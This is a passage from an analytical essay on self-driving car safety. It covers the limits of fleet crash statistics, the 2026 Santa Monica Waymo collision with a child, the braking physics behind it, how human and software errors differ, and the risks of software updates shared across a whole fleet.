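| The same | 0.093 | 91% | 92% |
| 10 times | 0.93 | 39% | 91% |
| 100 times | 9.3 | 0.01% | 82% |

A fleet ten times as dangerous to these children could easily have hit none of them so far, and its overall record would look almost the same. If the fleet were a hundred times as dangerous to them, its average would still be excellent, although somebody would probably notice nine similar crashes.

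Fleet data cannot easily rule out the tenfold case. Under the rule used earlier for school buses, the cars would have to drive almost 9 billion miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. By then the software would have changed many times, so the early miles would be weak evidence about the current version. The human rate is also unknown, because public crash data contain few details about each case.

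Estimates based on few crashes can change a lot, as the figures for cyclists show. Teoh and colleagues counted 3 Waymo crashes with cyclists in 50 million miles, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later figures show 9 cyclist injury crashes where 65 were expected, which is 86% fewer. The methods differ, but the first estimate was too uncertain to show whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers.

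Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes in the areas where it operates. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in only about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

A few hundred approaches to a pedal car on a closed road would therefore reveal more about that case than the whole fleet's mileage.

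### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in clear, dry weather. It braked but hit her with the front right of the car. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

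Waymo said its software detected a girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. The company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

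That estimate is plausible for a driver travelling at the same speed. If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, it took about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph. A driver who started braking only 0.3 seconds later than the car would have hit the girl at 14 mph, and one who started half a second later would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

The weakness of the comparison is that it assumes the human driver would also have been doing 17 mph. If a car starts braking at speed $v_0$ and covers a distance $d$ while slowing at a rate $a$, it hits the child at a speed given by

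$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad.$$

Waymo's figures give $2ad = 17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, in miles per hour squared. A car that began braking at the same point at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her, because $15^2$ is only 225. The car could have stopped in time from any speed up to just under 16 mph. A human driver going 10 mph would also have stopped in time, even after reacting 0.3 seconds later than the car.

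The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that the car had probably been speeding moments before. That is possible, but the NTSB has published only one speed for the car, which had recently turned at a junction and may have gone above 15 mph only after leaving the zone.

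The car's concept of a pedestrian does not seem to have failed. According to Waymo, the software detected the girl and braked as soon as any part of her was visible. Until then the SUV hid her, so better classification of camera images could not have revealed her. It is unclear whether the software should have expected a child. It was drop-off time at a nearby school, and there were other children, a crossing guard and a line of cars. A person with the common sense Mitchell describes would know that car doors open at drop-off time and that children run. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" in those conditions.

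If the software did not connect the queue with children who might run out, its concept of a school drop-off was shallow. If it did make the connection but still treated 17 mph as slow enough, any fault was in planning. Waymo could help distinguish these explanations by comparing its cars' speeds on that street at drop-off time with their speeds on quiet Sundays, after adjusting for speed limits and traffic. If the speeds were the same, the software was probably making little use of what the scene implied.

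A human driver might not have been more careful. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause of the collision.

### How human errors differ

People's concepts can be shallow too. *The Illusion of Depth*, an essay on gwern.net, points out that people feel they know how a bicycle works or what a coin looks like, but do badly when tested. Many also give the wrong answer when asked whether a ball dropped from a moving car falls straight down. The essay argues that people get by largely on habit, trial and error, and help from others and their surroundings.

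A driver can hold a false theory about how balls fall and still brake when one rolls into the road. Safe driving therefore requires only the knowledge that affects what the driver should do. People seldom fail to understand that someone in a toy car is a child. They more often drive badly because of impairment, drowsiness and lapses of attention, which IIHS president David Harkey mentions in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is a fair measure of how people drive now, but a low standard for how well a person can drive.

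The kinds of crashes differ as well. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large. When a driverless car was in a fairly serious rear-end crash, it was usually the one in front, whereas human drivers are, on average, as often behind as in front. A drowsy driver might drift off the road or run into the car ahead. A computer does not get tired, but it is more likely to do something an alert person never would, as when the Cruise robotaxi ran a woman over and then dragged her along the street.

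Some collisions are hard for anyone to avoid. In a simulator test in *GuardAD* (2026), a pedestrian suddenly ran into the car's lane. An experienced human driver hit the pedestrian in 7 of 20 trials. DriveLM, a driving model that uses language, hit the pedestrian in 13 of 20 trials on its own and in 8 of 20 with the paper's safety system added. With so few trials, the difference between the human driver's 7 collisions and DriveLM's 13 could easily be due to chance.

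### One error across a fleet

Cars that run the same software have the same faults, as Waymo's cars did around school buses. Human drivers make most of their mistakes independently, so one driver's lapse in Phoenix does not make a driver in Austin more likely to have one.

If 3,000 human drivers each meet a certain difficult situation once a week, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting it wrong, they will make about three errors a week. If 3,000 self-driving cars share software that is replaced every week, and each version has a 0.1% chance of containing a fault that makes every car fail, the long-run average is the same, but about one week in 1,000 will have 3,000 errors and the rest will have none. Real faults rarely affect every car every time, but they do cause failures in clusters. KQED reported that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos blocked streets at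 once and the company had to suspend its service.

Such failures become more visible as fleets grow. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Miles driven rose about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. Part of the drop in the rate may be due to a June 2025 change that exempted more minor crashes from federal reporting. A larger fleet also encounters rare situations more often. At the estimated 187 million miles driven in 2025, something that happens once in 100 million miles would happen about twice a year.

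Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can send a correction to every car within days, while one person's lesson from a near miss doesn't help other drivers. Engineers can also diagnose a fault more easily from several similar failures than from one. But an update corrects only what the engineers have understood, as the continuing school-bus violations showed, and it can spread a new fault to every car just as quickly.

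Developers can reduce that danger by releasing an update to a few cars first, although a small trial may miss a rare fault. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and an update causes one dangerous error every 2 million miles. A one-week trial in 5% of the cars would cover 200,000 miles and have only about a 10% chance of revealing the error. If the company then installed the update everywhere, it could expect two such errors in the first week.
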